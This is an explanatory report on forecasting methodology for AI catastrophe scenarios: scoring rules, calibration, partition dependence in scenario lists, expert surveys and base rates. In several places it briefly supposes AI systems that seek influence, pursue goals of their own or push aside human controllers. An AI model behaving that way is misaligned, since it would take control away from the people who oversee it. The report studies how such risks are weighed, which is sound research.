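# Expert judgement and calibration in weighting speculative AI risk scenarios

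## Probability shares, funding weights and how forecasts are scored

Governments, charities and AI companies spend money to prevent catastrophes that advanced AI might cause. Most of these catastrophes have never happened, so nobody can estimate their frequency from past data. The people who set priorities instead ask experts to estimate the probability of each one. The methods come largely from weather forecasting and intelligence analysis, where forecasters can usually check their estimates within days or months. Forecasters of AI catastrophes may have to wait decades to check theirs, or may never be able to.

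In this report, a scenario is a description of how AI could cause great harm, specific enough that one can tell whether it happened. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

### Three numbers that funders confuse

Take a foundation with $10 million to divide among three scenarios. In the first, misalignment, AI systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend and people fail to stop them. In the second, misuse, people deliberately turn AI to mass harm, for instance by designing a pathogen with its help. In the third, power concentration, a small group uses AI to take lasting control of a state or of the world. The foundation's advisers define the three so that they cannot overlap, and give these (invented) figures for existential catastrophe:

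| Scenario | Probability by 2100 | Probability share | Risk that the $10 million would remove if spent here | Funding weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 3% | 60% | 0.01 percentage points | 25% |
| Misuse | 1% | 20% | 0.03 percentage points | 50% |
| Power concentration | 1% | 20% | 0.01 percentage points | 25% |

A scenario's probability is the chance that it happens. Its probability share is that probability divided by the total risk, which is 5% here. A second set of advisers who thought AI a hundred times safer, with a total risk of 0.05%, could arrive at the same shares, so the foundation cannot tell from shares alone whether AI deserves its money. A scenario's share can also rise while its probability falls. If misalignment dropped from 3% to 2% and the other two scenarios dropped to 0.25% each, misalignment's share would rise from 60% to 80%.

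The funding weight is the part of the budget that goes to work on a scenario. It depends on what money can achieve, which the first two numbers don't measure. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes comparing policies by how much each lowers the probability of the event per dollar. In the table, misuse does best on this measure, although misalignment is three times as likely. But the ratio alone is not enough to set the budget. In one of the paper's examples, one policy costs $1 million and cuts a risk by 1%, while another costs $100 million and cuts it by 2%. The first is far more efficient, but a government with $100 million to spend and only these options should choose the more expensive one.

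All of this requires probabilities, which funders get either from domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject, or from superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. The choice matters because the two groups' estimates can differ widely. In 2022 both took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38%, according to Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A funder would want to know which group has the better record.

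### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. To check calibration, one groups past forecasts by their stated probability and counts how often the events in each group happened. The result can depend on how the forecasts are grouped. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) sorted one rainy season of daily forecasts for Niamey, Niger, into 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three calibration charts looked drastically different.

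A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of no use. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while a second says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the second lacks resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not.

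The Brier score takes in both qualities. For each settled question, that is, each question whose outcome is known, write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract this from the stated probability, and square the result. The mean of the squares is the score, and lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0 and a constant 50% scores 0.25. (Some authors, Karger and colleagues among them, double the figure, so scores from different publications may not be on the same scale.)

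The score splits into parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + outcome variance

With F for the forecast and Y for the outcome, *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) gives the exact terms, under the older names of reliability, resolution and uncertainty:

E[(F − Y)²] = E[(F − E[Y|F])²] − Var(E[Y|F]) + Var(Y)

Here E[Y|F] is how often events happened among questions given the same forecast. Miscalibration is the mean squared gap between forecasts and those frequencies. Resolution measures how far the frequencies spread around the overall average. Outcome variance equals o(1 − o), where o is the fraction of all the events that happened, so it depends on the questions and not on the forecaster.

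Ten invented forecasts show the sum at work:

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.80 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 1 × 0.81 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.85 |

The Brier score is 1.65 / 10 = 0.165. The 80% group is exactly calibrated, but 20% of the events in the 10% group happened, so miscalibration is ½ × 0² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. Half of all the events happened, and the rates in the two groups were 0.3 above and 0.3 below that average, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Outcome variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Miscalibration minus resolution plus outcome variance is 0.005 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.165, which matches the Brier score. Someone who answered 50% to all ten questions would have had no miscalibration but a worse score of 0.25. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) offers a rule of thumb that a useful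 forecaster has more resolution than miscalibration, since otherwise one could do as well by repeating the average.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning it rewards honest reporting. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q. Her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². She cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when q = p, so reporting any probability other than p makes her expected score worse.

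The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, but forecasters can still improve their averages by choosing which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster whose average score is p(1 − p) should skip every question with a probability between p and 1 − p, even if she knows that probability exactly. With an average of 0.09, for example, she should answer only when the probability is below 10% or above 90%. Records on different subjects are therefore hard to compare. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for a large grantmaker, Muehlhauser (2019) points out that people who forecast sports or weather may score better than people who forecast rare disasters just because their questions are easier.

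### Why records say little about rare events

Superforecasters became known through forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) report that over four years and more than 400 questions, their programme's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, including a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information. That is strong evidence of skill on a particular kind of question. The organisers chose events that experts considered 10% to 90% likely, and according to Muehlhauser, most of the forecasts looked one to six months ahead. An AI catastrophe is less likely than those events, on most estimates, and further away.

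Suppose there are 100 independent questions about possible disasters. If each disaster has a true probability of 1%, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the true probability is 0.1%, the chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%. A record with no disasters is therefore unsurprising at either rate. Someone who began with even odds on the two rates should, after seeing that record, put about 71% on the lower one. Ruling out a 1% rate at the usual 5% significance level takes about 300 questions with no disasters, and ruling out a 0.1% rate takes about 3,000.

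Brier scores make the difference even harder to see. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001, a gap of about 0.0001. On an everyday question where the event happens, the gap between forecasts of 70% and 60% is 0.07, about seven hundred times as large. In any record that mixes the two kinds of question, the everyday ones determine the ranking, and a tenfold disagreement about catastrophe has almost no effect.

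*The problem with the Brier score* gives an example that suggests another scoring rule might help. If an event has a true chance of 10%, a forecast of zero gets a better (lower) expected Brier score than a forecast of 25% (0.10 against 0.1125), even though the first forecaster has called a fairly common event impossible. A forecast of 10% still beats both, so the rule remains proper. But for funding decisions the zero is a much worse mistake than the 25%, because a funder who acted on it would spend nothing. Karger and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for existential risks for this reason. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event occurs.

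The logarithmic score penalises forecasters who wrongly rule things out much more than those who exaggerate small risks, and Narayanan and Kapoor build their case on that asymmetry. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead, we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and the requirement would fall to something like a hundred thousand under either rule, which is still hundreds of times more than the intelligence tournaments had.

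Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an unsure forecaster who fears the infinite penalty will rationally report the high end of her range. This seems too strong. Under a proper scoring rule, her best report is the mean of her beliefs, as they acknowledge in a note, though that mean can be well above her typical guess. For example, a forecaster who gives equal weight to one in a million and 10% should report about 5%.

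Seismologists also forecast events with low probabilities, but they can divide a map into thousands of cells and forecast each one. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) tests scoring rules at an event probability of 0.1% with 2,000 to 20,000 cells, and recommends checking before any data arrive whether the expected number of cases is enough to distinguish two forecasts. AI catastrophe offers too few cases to pass this check. Forecasts of a quantity, such as the number of deaths in a disaster, are also harder to score. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) cites a proof that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, and shows that using several rules together does not solve this problem.

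Tetlock and colleagues accept much of this. They see "sound statistical reasons" to expect their methods to become less effective as events become rarer, and say nobody knows at what point the methods stop helping. They argue that a society that cannot prepare for every threat has to rank them, and that anyone who ranks them is already using probabilities, stated or not. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Hickman (2024) adds that one can at least track who is repeatedly wrong about near-term AI developments and trust those people less on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think AI milestones are worth forecasting. The dispute is about whether skill at forecasting near and common events carries over to remote and rare ones, which a forecaster's Brier score on near and common events does not show.

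### When nobody can keep score, and when the forecast changes the outcome

Even with more data, a proper scoring rule would not guarantee honest forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record that it had happened. By early 2025, 1,285 people had answered *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* on the public forecasting site Metaculus, and their median forecast was 1%. They can be scored only if the answer is no, in which case the Brier score of a forecast q is q². Lower Brier scores are better, so forecasters get the best score by reporting zero, whatever they believe.

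People could still score forecasts of catastrophes milder than extinction, because some would survive. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament therefore asked about events that kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, as well as about extinction. But most people who forecast for 2100 won't live to see their scores. Proposals to score them sooner, based on how well they predict one another's answers, measure agreement rather than truth. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who helped to run the tournament, said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

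A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts by changing what people do. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered that some forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Suppose that the risk from AI is 10% if nobody acts, and that each percentage point in a published forecast leads funders to fund work that lowers the risk by one point. A forecast of 10% then lowers the risk to zero, a forecast of 2% lowers it to 8%, and only a forecast of 5% comes true, because it lowers the risk to 5%.

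When the response to a forecast jumps at a threshold, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid-19 case in which officials order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large outbreak exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents one. High and low forecasts both prove false as a result. The paper proposes conditional forecasts, which give one probability of an outbreak if officials act and another if they do not.

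A funder needs conditional forecasts anyway. In the AI example, the useful numbers are the 10% probability if nobody acts and the lower probability if a given grant is made, rather than the 5% forecast that comes true. Scoring such a pair is awkward because only one of the two conditions occurs, so the forecast for the other can't be checked. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules do not, in general, guarantee correct answers here. The forecast still influences which condition occurs, so a forecaster can gain by steering people toward the one that is easier to predict.

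## Drawing up the list of scenarios

The foundation in the earlier example started from a list of three scenarios that could not overlap. How such a list is worded and divided affects the answers. The same scenario can receive a share of the probability ten or more percentage points higher on one list than on another that covers the same dangers.

### Threshold, deadline, condition and catch-all

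Each scenario needs a harm threshold and a deadline, or the experts will estimate different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how much both affect the estimates. The institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median was 5% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. With the same assumption and harm threshold, it was 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100.

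Exact wording also helps decide awkward cases, even when the resulting rule may seem too narrow. The institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this, because Anthropic had already released both.

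*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) reports the probabilities that 59 people invited to a summit gave for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. The median was 25%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The comments show that respondents had different events in mind. One did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which in their view might not be bad in itself. A third wondered how much most people control their own time even today. Some of the spread must come from these different interpretations, though nobody can tell how much.

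To get shares, one also has to state a condition, such as "given that an AI catastrophe occurs by 2100". Experts who put the total risk at 0.1% and at 50% can then give comparable answers. The condition may also need to describe the world, for example how fast AI advances. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the probability of a catastrophe from AI and from any cause, and divided the first by the second. The median expert attributes 67% of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if AI advances rapidly, and roughly 30% if it advances slowly. These figures are AI's share of all catastrophic risk, but each scenario's share of AI risk could easily depend on the pace of progress too.

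Finally, the list needs an "other" item. Without one, an expert who thinks the most likely catastrophe is missing from the list has to assign its probability to scenarios she considers less likely.

### What to do with overlaps

The shares add up to 100% only if every catastrophe falls under exactly one item. Suppose a military faction uses AI systems to take over a country, and the systems, which have goals of their own, later push the faction aside. This could count as either power concentration or misalignment.

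Take an expert who imagines 100 AI catastrophes. In 40 of them the cause is misalignment alone, in 20 it is power concentration alone, in 15 it is the mixed story just told, and in 25 it is something else. Her answers depend on what the list tells her to do with the 15:

| Rule for the mixed cases | Misalignment | Power concentration | Mixed | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, so she counts them twice | 55% | 35% | – | 25% | 115% |
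| Count by who ends up in control | 55% | 20% | – | 25% | 100% |
| Count by who started it | 40% | 35% | – | 25% | 100% |
| Give them their own item | 40% | 20% | 15% | 25% | 100% |

An organiser who receives the first row might scale its figures down to total 100%. Misalignment would then get 48%, power concentration 30% and everything else 22%. The 22% is wrong under any of the rules, even though "everything else" didn't overlap with the other scenarios.

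The second and third rows are both legitimate, and misalignment's share differs between them by 15 points. The fourth row is usually the most useful for a funder, because work against either cause might have prevented the mixed cases. A funder who sees those cases under only one heading will undervalue work on the other cause.

The same problem arises in separating AI risks from other risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, people who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Those who attributed less of the risk to AI considered the other routes substantial risks in their own right. The two groups may disagree less about what will happen than about whether a nuclear war in which AI played some part counts as an AI catastrophe.

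One scenario can also prevent a later one. If a war destroys civilisation in 2040, no misaligned system can take over in 2060. Experts should therefore be instructed to judge which scenario happens first. A simple way to test a draft list is to write a dozen short stories of catastrophe, including some that are deliberately hard to classify, and have two people sort them independently. Wherever they disagree, the definitions need more work.

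### The 2020 survey of scenario shares

In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent an online survey to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and received 75 replies (56%). Earlier surveys had asked how likely an AI catastrophe was. This one asked respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and to say which kind it was. They could choose among five scenarios and "other":

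| Scenario | Description, shortened |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and people die out or lose all influence over the future |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence |
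| War | People fight a war that developments in AI made worse, and it would not have been a catastrophe without them |
| Misuse | One or more actors deliberately misuse AI, outside such a war |

The first scenario takes its name from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the next two come from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*. All three are forms of misalignment.

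The median share for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were 15% to 18% for the five and 25% for "other". (The medians do not add up to 100%, for reasons covered under methods of combining answers.) On average, no scenario stood out, although researchers had written far more about the first than about the others.

Individual respondents, however, did not find the scenarios equally likely. Of the 75, 96% gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, was between 15 and 31 percentage points wide, depending on the scenario. For "Superintelligence" it ran from 5% to 20%.

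Another measure, the mean absolute deviation (the average distance of the answers from their mean), was between 9 and 18 points. For comparison, Clarke and his colleagues calculated that it would be about 28 points if respondents were split into six equal camps, each completely certain of a different option. The actual deviations were roughly a third to two thirds of that figure.

They were also unsure of their answers. On a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as they would be about a fair die), the median confidence was 2. The organisers had asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the low confidence. 69% said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since they entered the field. Some may have done so because they came to expect another catastrophe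 to happen first, rather than because they found the scenario less plausible.

Readers soon criticised the survey's definitions, including that of an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that advanced AI would have prevented if anyone had built it in time. The organisers replied that they meant to include such cases but should have said so, and that they could not tell how respondents had understood the question. Another reader objected that the definition combined the dangers of too much AI with those of too little, which call for opposite remedies. The organisers defended the combination because different decisions about AI could avert both, but they acknowledged problems with keeping the scenarios mutually exclusive and advised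 taking the results "with a grain of salt".

Judged by the requirements above, the survey had two further weaknesses. Neither the definition nor the scenario descriptions gave a deadline, and it was partly unclear what the largest item, "other", covered. Some respondents described what they had in mind, but nobody had published an account of most of those scenarios.

The survey's respondents answered more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so their shares should not be treated as current expert opinion. Several later surveys cover similar ground. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) measured how convincing AI experts found various threat models (accounts of how AI might cause harm). In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 risks. The 2026 survey of summit attendees asked which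 kinds of risk deserved more or fewer resources. None of these gives a set of exclusive scenarios whose shares add up to 100%, and such shares cannot be calculated from ratings of persuasiveness or preferences about resources.

### How splitting an item raises its total

The means of the 2020 survey also look suspicious because they are close to an equal split. An equal split over six options gives each one 16.7%, and the five named scenarios averaged 15% to 18%. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's probability judgements drift toward an equal split over whatever categories they are shown, a tendency now called partition dependence.

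The early evidence comes from fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) describes an experiment that used a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The tree's seven branches included the battery, the ignition, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". One group of experienced mechanics saw the whole tree and estimated how many of 100 cars that would not start belonged to each branch. A second group did the same with three branches missing. The second group should have assigned all the cars from the missing branches to "all other problems", but that branch grew by only about half the required amount. If the missing branches accounted for 30 cars, for instance, about 15 went to "all other problems" and the other 15 to the remaining specific branches.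 People who were not mechanics did much worse.

A list of AI scenarios therefore needs a catch-all, but respondents will probably give it too little weight. The 2020 respondents gave "other" more weight than any named scenario, which suggests they took it seriously but does not show that they gave it enough.

*Fault Trees* also reports that people judged the same set of causes to be more important when it appeared as two branches instead of one. Adding detail, either to the whole tree or to some branches, had only small effects. Someone drafting a list of scenarios can therefore describe each one at length fairly safely, but should hesitate before listing a sub-type as a separate item.

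Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, concluded that forgetting unlisted events only partly explains why the choice of list affects people's probabilities. They suggest that people also start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, they found the effect both for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. Knowledge of the subject weakened it, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about the subject adjusted better for missing branches, but not completely.

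A simple model makes it possible to calculate the effect. Clemen and Ulu, in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008), treat a judged probability as a mixture of an equal split and the person's evidence:

judged share = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × e

Here n is the number of items, and e is the share that the evidence alone would support. The weight of the equal split, w, ranges from 0 for someone who ignores how the list is divided to 1 for someone who gives every item the same share whatever the evidence.

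Suppose an expert has w = 0.3 and her evidence supports 50% for misalignment, 20% for misuse, 20% for power concentration and 10% for "other". She receives either a list of those four items or a six-item list that splits misuse into biological attacks, cyberattacks and attacks with autonomous weapons.

| | Evidence | Judged, four items | Judged, six items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 50% | 42.5% | 40% |
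| Misuse, in total | 20% | 21.5% | 29% |
| Power concentration | 20% | 21.5% | 19% |
| Other | 10% | 14.5% | 12% |

Misuse gains 7.5 percentage points because it now fills three of six places on the list instead of one of four: 0.3 × (3/6 − 1/4) = 0.075. A funder who set the budget by these shares would move $750,000 of every $10 million to misuse because the list was divided differently, even though the expert has learned nothing new about it.

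If the organisers ask for separate probabilities instead of shares, the estimates for the parts of a scenario can add up to more than the estimate for the whole. *Support Theory* (1994) collects experiments in which people judged an event more probable when the question spelled out its parts. Forcing the answers to sum to 100% hides this excess by lowering the probabilities of the other scenarios.

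### How large the effect is

A recent replication gives an idea of realistic values for w. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 353 people in several small studies to judge the probability of events whose wording suggested different sets of possibilities. For example, "Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week" suggests two possibilities, yes or no, while "The hottest day next week will be Sunday" describes the same event but suggests seven, one for each day. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans, each of whom saw every question in one of the two styles.

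The table shows their average answers. The last column gives w under the mixture model. If the evidence is the same under both wordings, w is the difference between the two averages divided by the difference between the two equal splits.

| Event | Equal split, yes/no wording and list wording | Mean, yes/no wording | Mean, list wording | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50% and 14% | 31.9% | 26.7% | 0.15 |
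| Michigan wins a league of seven teams | 50% and 14% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 0.08 |
| IBM's share price rises most of 30 | 50% and 3% | 19.8% | 18.0% | 0.04 |
| The warmest day falls on a weekday | 50% and 71% | 56.8% | 66.9% | 0.47 |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs for 100 applicants | 50% and 10% | 59.9% | 47.5% | 0.31 |

The gap for IBM could easily be chance, and the one for Michigan is statistically significant on one test but not on another. The other three are solid. The effects were generally weaker than in 2003. The difference between the groups fell from 0.87 standard deviations to 0.48 for the warmest day, and from 0.47 to 0.40 for the job applicant. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025), written for the body that reviewed the replication, judged it successful overall but also noted that the effects were smaller.

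The job question is the closest to expert judgement, because participants read part of a letter of recommendation before answering. It also shows that an equal split can be a sensible starting point, since ten jobs for 100 applicants gives each a 10% chance. Yet the average answer was close to 50%, even under the wording that pointed toward 10%.

One result did not replicate at all. In 2003, 23% of participants preferred a gamble on a share to a guaranteed $10 with the yes/no wording, and 11% did with the list wording. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%. The wording may therefore affect the numbers people state more than the choices they make, although participants in the replication, unlike those in 2003, had no chance of winning the money.

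Real money doesn't always remove the effect. The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, describes a study of betting and prediction markets that found partition dependence in all four of its datasets. Markets predicted economic indicators adequately but leaned toward equal probabilities for the traded outcomes. In horse racing, bettors rated long shots more highly when fewer horses ran. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) reports a similar leaning in people who divide a budget.

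None of these experiments used AI scenarios or AI experts. Specialists know more than the replication's participants, which should lower w. But the 2020 respondents rated their confidence at 2 out of 6, and Fox and Clemen's results suggest that people who know little about a question rely more on the equal split. A value of w between 0.1 and 0.4 seems a reasonable guess for a panel of this kind.

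### Equal split or real disagreement

The 2020 respondents may have divided 100% equally among the six options. The averages are compatible with this, and the median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a total of 50%, which an equal split would also produce.

But real disagreement can produce the same averages. If a sixth of the respondents firmly believed in each option, every mean would be 16.7% without any bias. The individual answers are more informative. In the mixture model, the equal split contributes w/n to every item, so nobody can give an item less than that. With six items, someone who gives any of them 5% or less must have a w of at most 0.3, and someone who gives one of them 70% or more must have a w of at most 0.36. In the 2020 survey, 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less, so most were not simply splitting evenly.

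These limits depend on the model. A respondent might instead cross out two scenarios as absurd and split the rest evenly, which would combine very low answers with a strong bias. A w of 0.3 is also compatible with the data and large enough to matter. If the evidence supports 50% for misalignment, the 2020 list does not change that figure, because an equal split also gives its three misalignment scenarios a total of 50%. But if the organisers had merged those three into one item and kept war, misuse and "other", respondents with a w of 0.3 would have reported 42.5%.

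To separate the two explanations, the organisers could draw up two six-item lists that cover the same risks, assign them at random, and compare the total probabilities given to misalignment. List A would keep the three misalignment scenarios and have one item each for war, misuse and "other". List B would have one item for misalignment, one for war, three for kinds of misuse, and one for "other". If people only disagree, the two groups' totals should differ by no more than chance. If the equal split influences their answers, list A should produce a higher total by w × (3/6 − 1/6), or 10 percentage points when w is 0.3.

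The 2020 survey would have been too small for this. Suppose that the totals for misalignment vary between people with a standard deviation of 25 points. Each group would then need about 98 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the 5% significance level. If everyone instead answers both lists a few weeks apart, and each person's two answers correlate at 0.7, about 30 people in total are enough, though some may remember their first answers and repeat them. The second design also shows whether individuals rank the scenarios in the same order under both lists, as people with settled views would be expected to.

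### Reducing the effect of the list

The simplest remedy is to use several lists, assign them to experts at random, and publish the results of each. A funder who sees misuse at 21.5% on one list and 29% on another at least knows that the figure is uncertain. Averaging the two does not remove the bias. The average is about 25%, which is further from the 20% that the evidence supports than the better list's 21.5%.

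Shares judged from two lists can be used to estimate w and correct for it, as well as averaged. Misuse had one of the four places on the first list and three of the six on the second, so its equal split rose by 25 points, while its judged share rose by 7.5. Dividing 7.5 by 25 gives w = 0.3. Using this value in the model for the first list gives (21.5 − 0.3 × 25) / 0.7 = 20%, the share supported by the evidence. Real answers will be noisier, and the calculation assumes that w is the same for both lists.

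It also helps to divide the list into scenarios of roughly equal weight, so that an even split of probability across them would match the evidence. The weights aren't known in advance, but a rough pilot can show that, say, one scenario gets 45% and another 2%. The organisers can then divide the first and merge the second with a similar scenario.

Changing the form of the answer helps only somewhat. *Support Theory* found that the summed estimates for the parts exceed the estimate for the whole by less when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities. That is a reason to ask "in how many of 100 such catastrophes?", but the mechanics with the incomplete fault tree were also estimating frequencies, and the list still affected their answers. Asking for a lower and an upper probability is not enough either, because *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that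 these ranges also depend on the list.

Clemen and Ulu's remedy uses a property they call interior additivity, which they developed for quantities such as tomorrow's temperature. If someone states the probability that it will be below 20 degrees, and then the probability that it will be below 25, they have answered two yes/no questions. In the mixture model, both answers include the same contribution from the equal split, w/2. Subtracting the first from the second cancels that contribution and leaves (1 − w) times the evidence for the interval between 20 and 25 degrees, which is "interior" because it has a cutoff on both sides.

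The same subtraction works on paper for scenarios. Take again the expert with w = 0.3 and evidence of 50% for misalignment and 20% for misuse. Given that an AI catastrophe occurs, she answers three yes/no questions:

- Is it misalignment? 0.15 + 0.7 × 50% = 50%
- Is it misuse? 0.15 + 0.7 × 20% = 29%
- Is it one or the other? 0.15 + 0.7 × 70% = 64%

Subtracting the first answer from the third gives 14% for misuse, but she said 29% when asked directly. The 15-point difference is w/2, so w is 0.3. Dividing 14% by 1 − w, or 0.7, gives the 20% that her evidence supports.

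Clemen and Ulu call their evidence that the method reduces the bias preliminary, and it concerns quantities. People don't naturally think about "misalignment or misuse" the way they think about "below 25 degrees", so experts may simply add up their two earlier answers. Subtraction also magnifies errors. If each answer is typically off by 5 points, the corrected share for misuse is off by about 10 points even when w is known exactly, and a w estimated from one person's answers is off by about 17 points. Organisers who use the method should therefore estimate a single w from the whole panel's answers to many questions and apply it to everybody.

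## Estimating a scenario that has never happened

Once the list is settled, an expert needs an initial estimate for each scenario. She can use the base rate, which is the frequency of similar past events. She can break the scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply them. Or she can judge the scenario as a whole. These methods can give very different answers, so if she uses one for misalignment and another for misuse, the resulting shares may depend more on her choice of methods than on how likely the scenarios are.

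### Base rates

Forecasters of ordinary events usually start with a base rate. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, the forecaster Joseph Matveyenko recalls a mentor's advice to use the base rate as the first forecast and adjust it over time. He says finding the base rate is often the hardest step. A big advantage of a base rate is that other people can check the count behind it.

No AI catastrophe has happened, so an estimate based on past events depends on how many cases one counts as comparable. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation, gives an event that has not happened in n cases a probability of 1/(n + 2) of happening in the next one. Humans have survived for about 3,000 centuries, which gives a 1/3,002, or 0.03%, probability of extinction in the next century. Someone who instead counts 20 powerful technologies, from farming to nuclear weapons, none of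 which ended humanity, gets 1/22, or 4.5%, for AI. Both counts are defensible, but the second estimate is more than a hundred times higher. Humanity's long survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because only a species that survived could look back and count the centuries, however dangerous they were.

Other people choose a reference class in which the feared outcome has already happened. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, discusses one such case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The argument is that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be wary of building anything more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing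 to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build AI.

Past cases are more useful for estimating parts of a scenario than the whole. One of Carlsmith's steps requires AI systems to cause more than $1 trillion in damage, and he compares this with Hurricane Katrina (about $160 billion), the Chernobyl accident ($770 billion) and Covid-19 in the United States ($16 trillion). To judge whether people would react to early accidents, he looks at how some countries cut back nuclear power after nuclear accidents, and how people have refrained from cloning humans. These comparisons don't give a probability for the whole scenario, but they are better evidence on those steps than intuition alone.

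### Carlsmith's six steps

A chain of steps relies on a basic rule of probability:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

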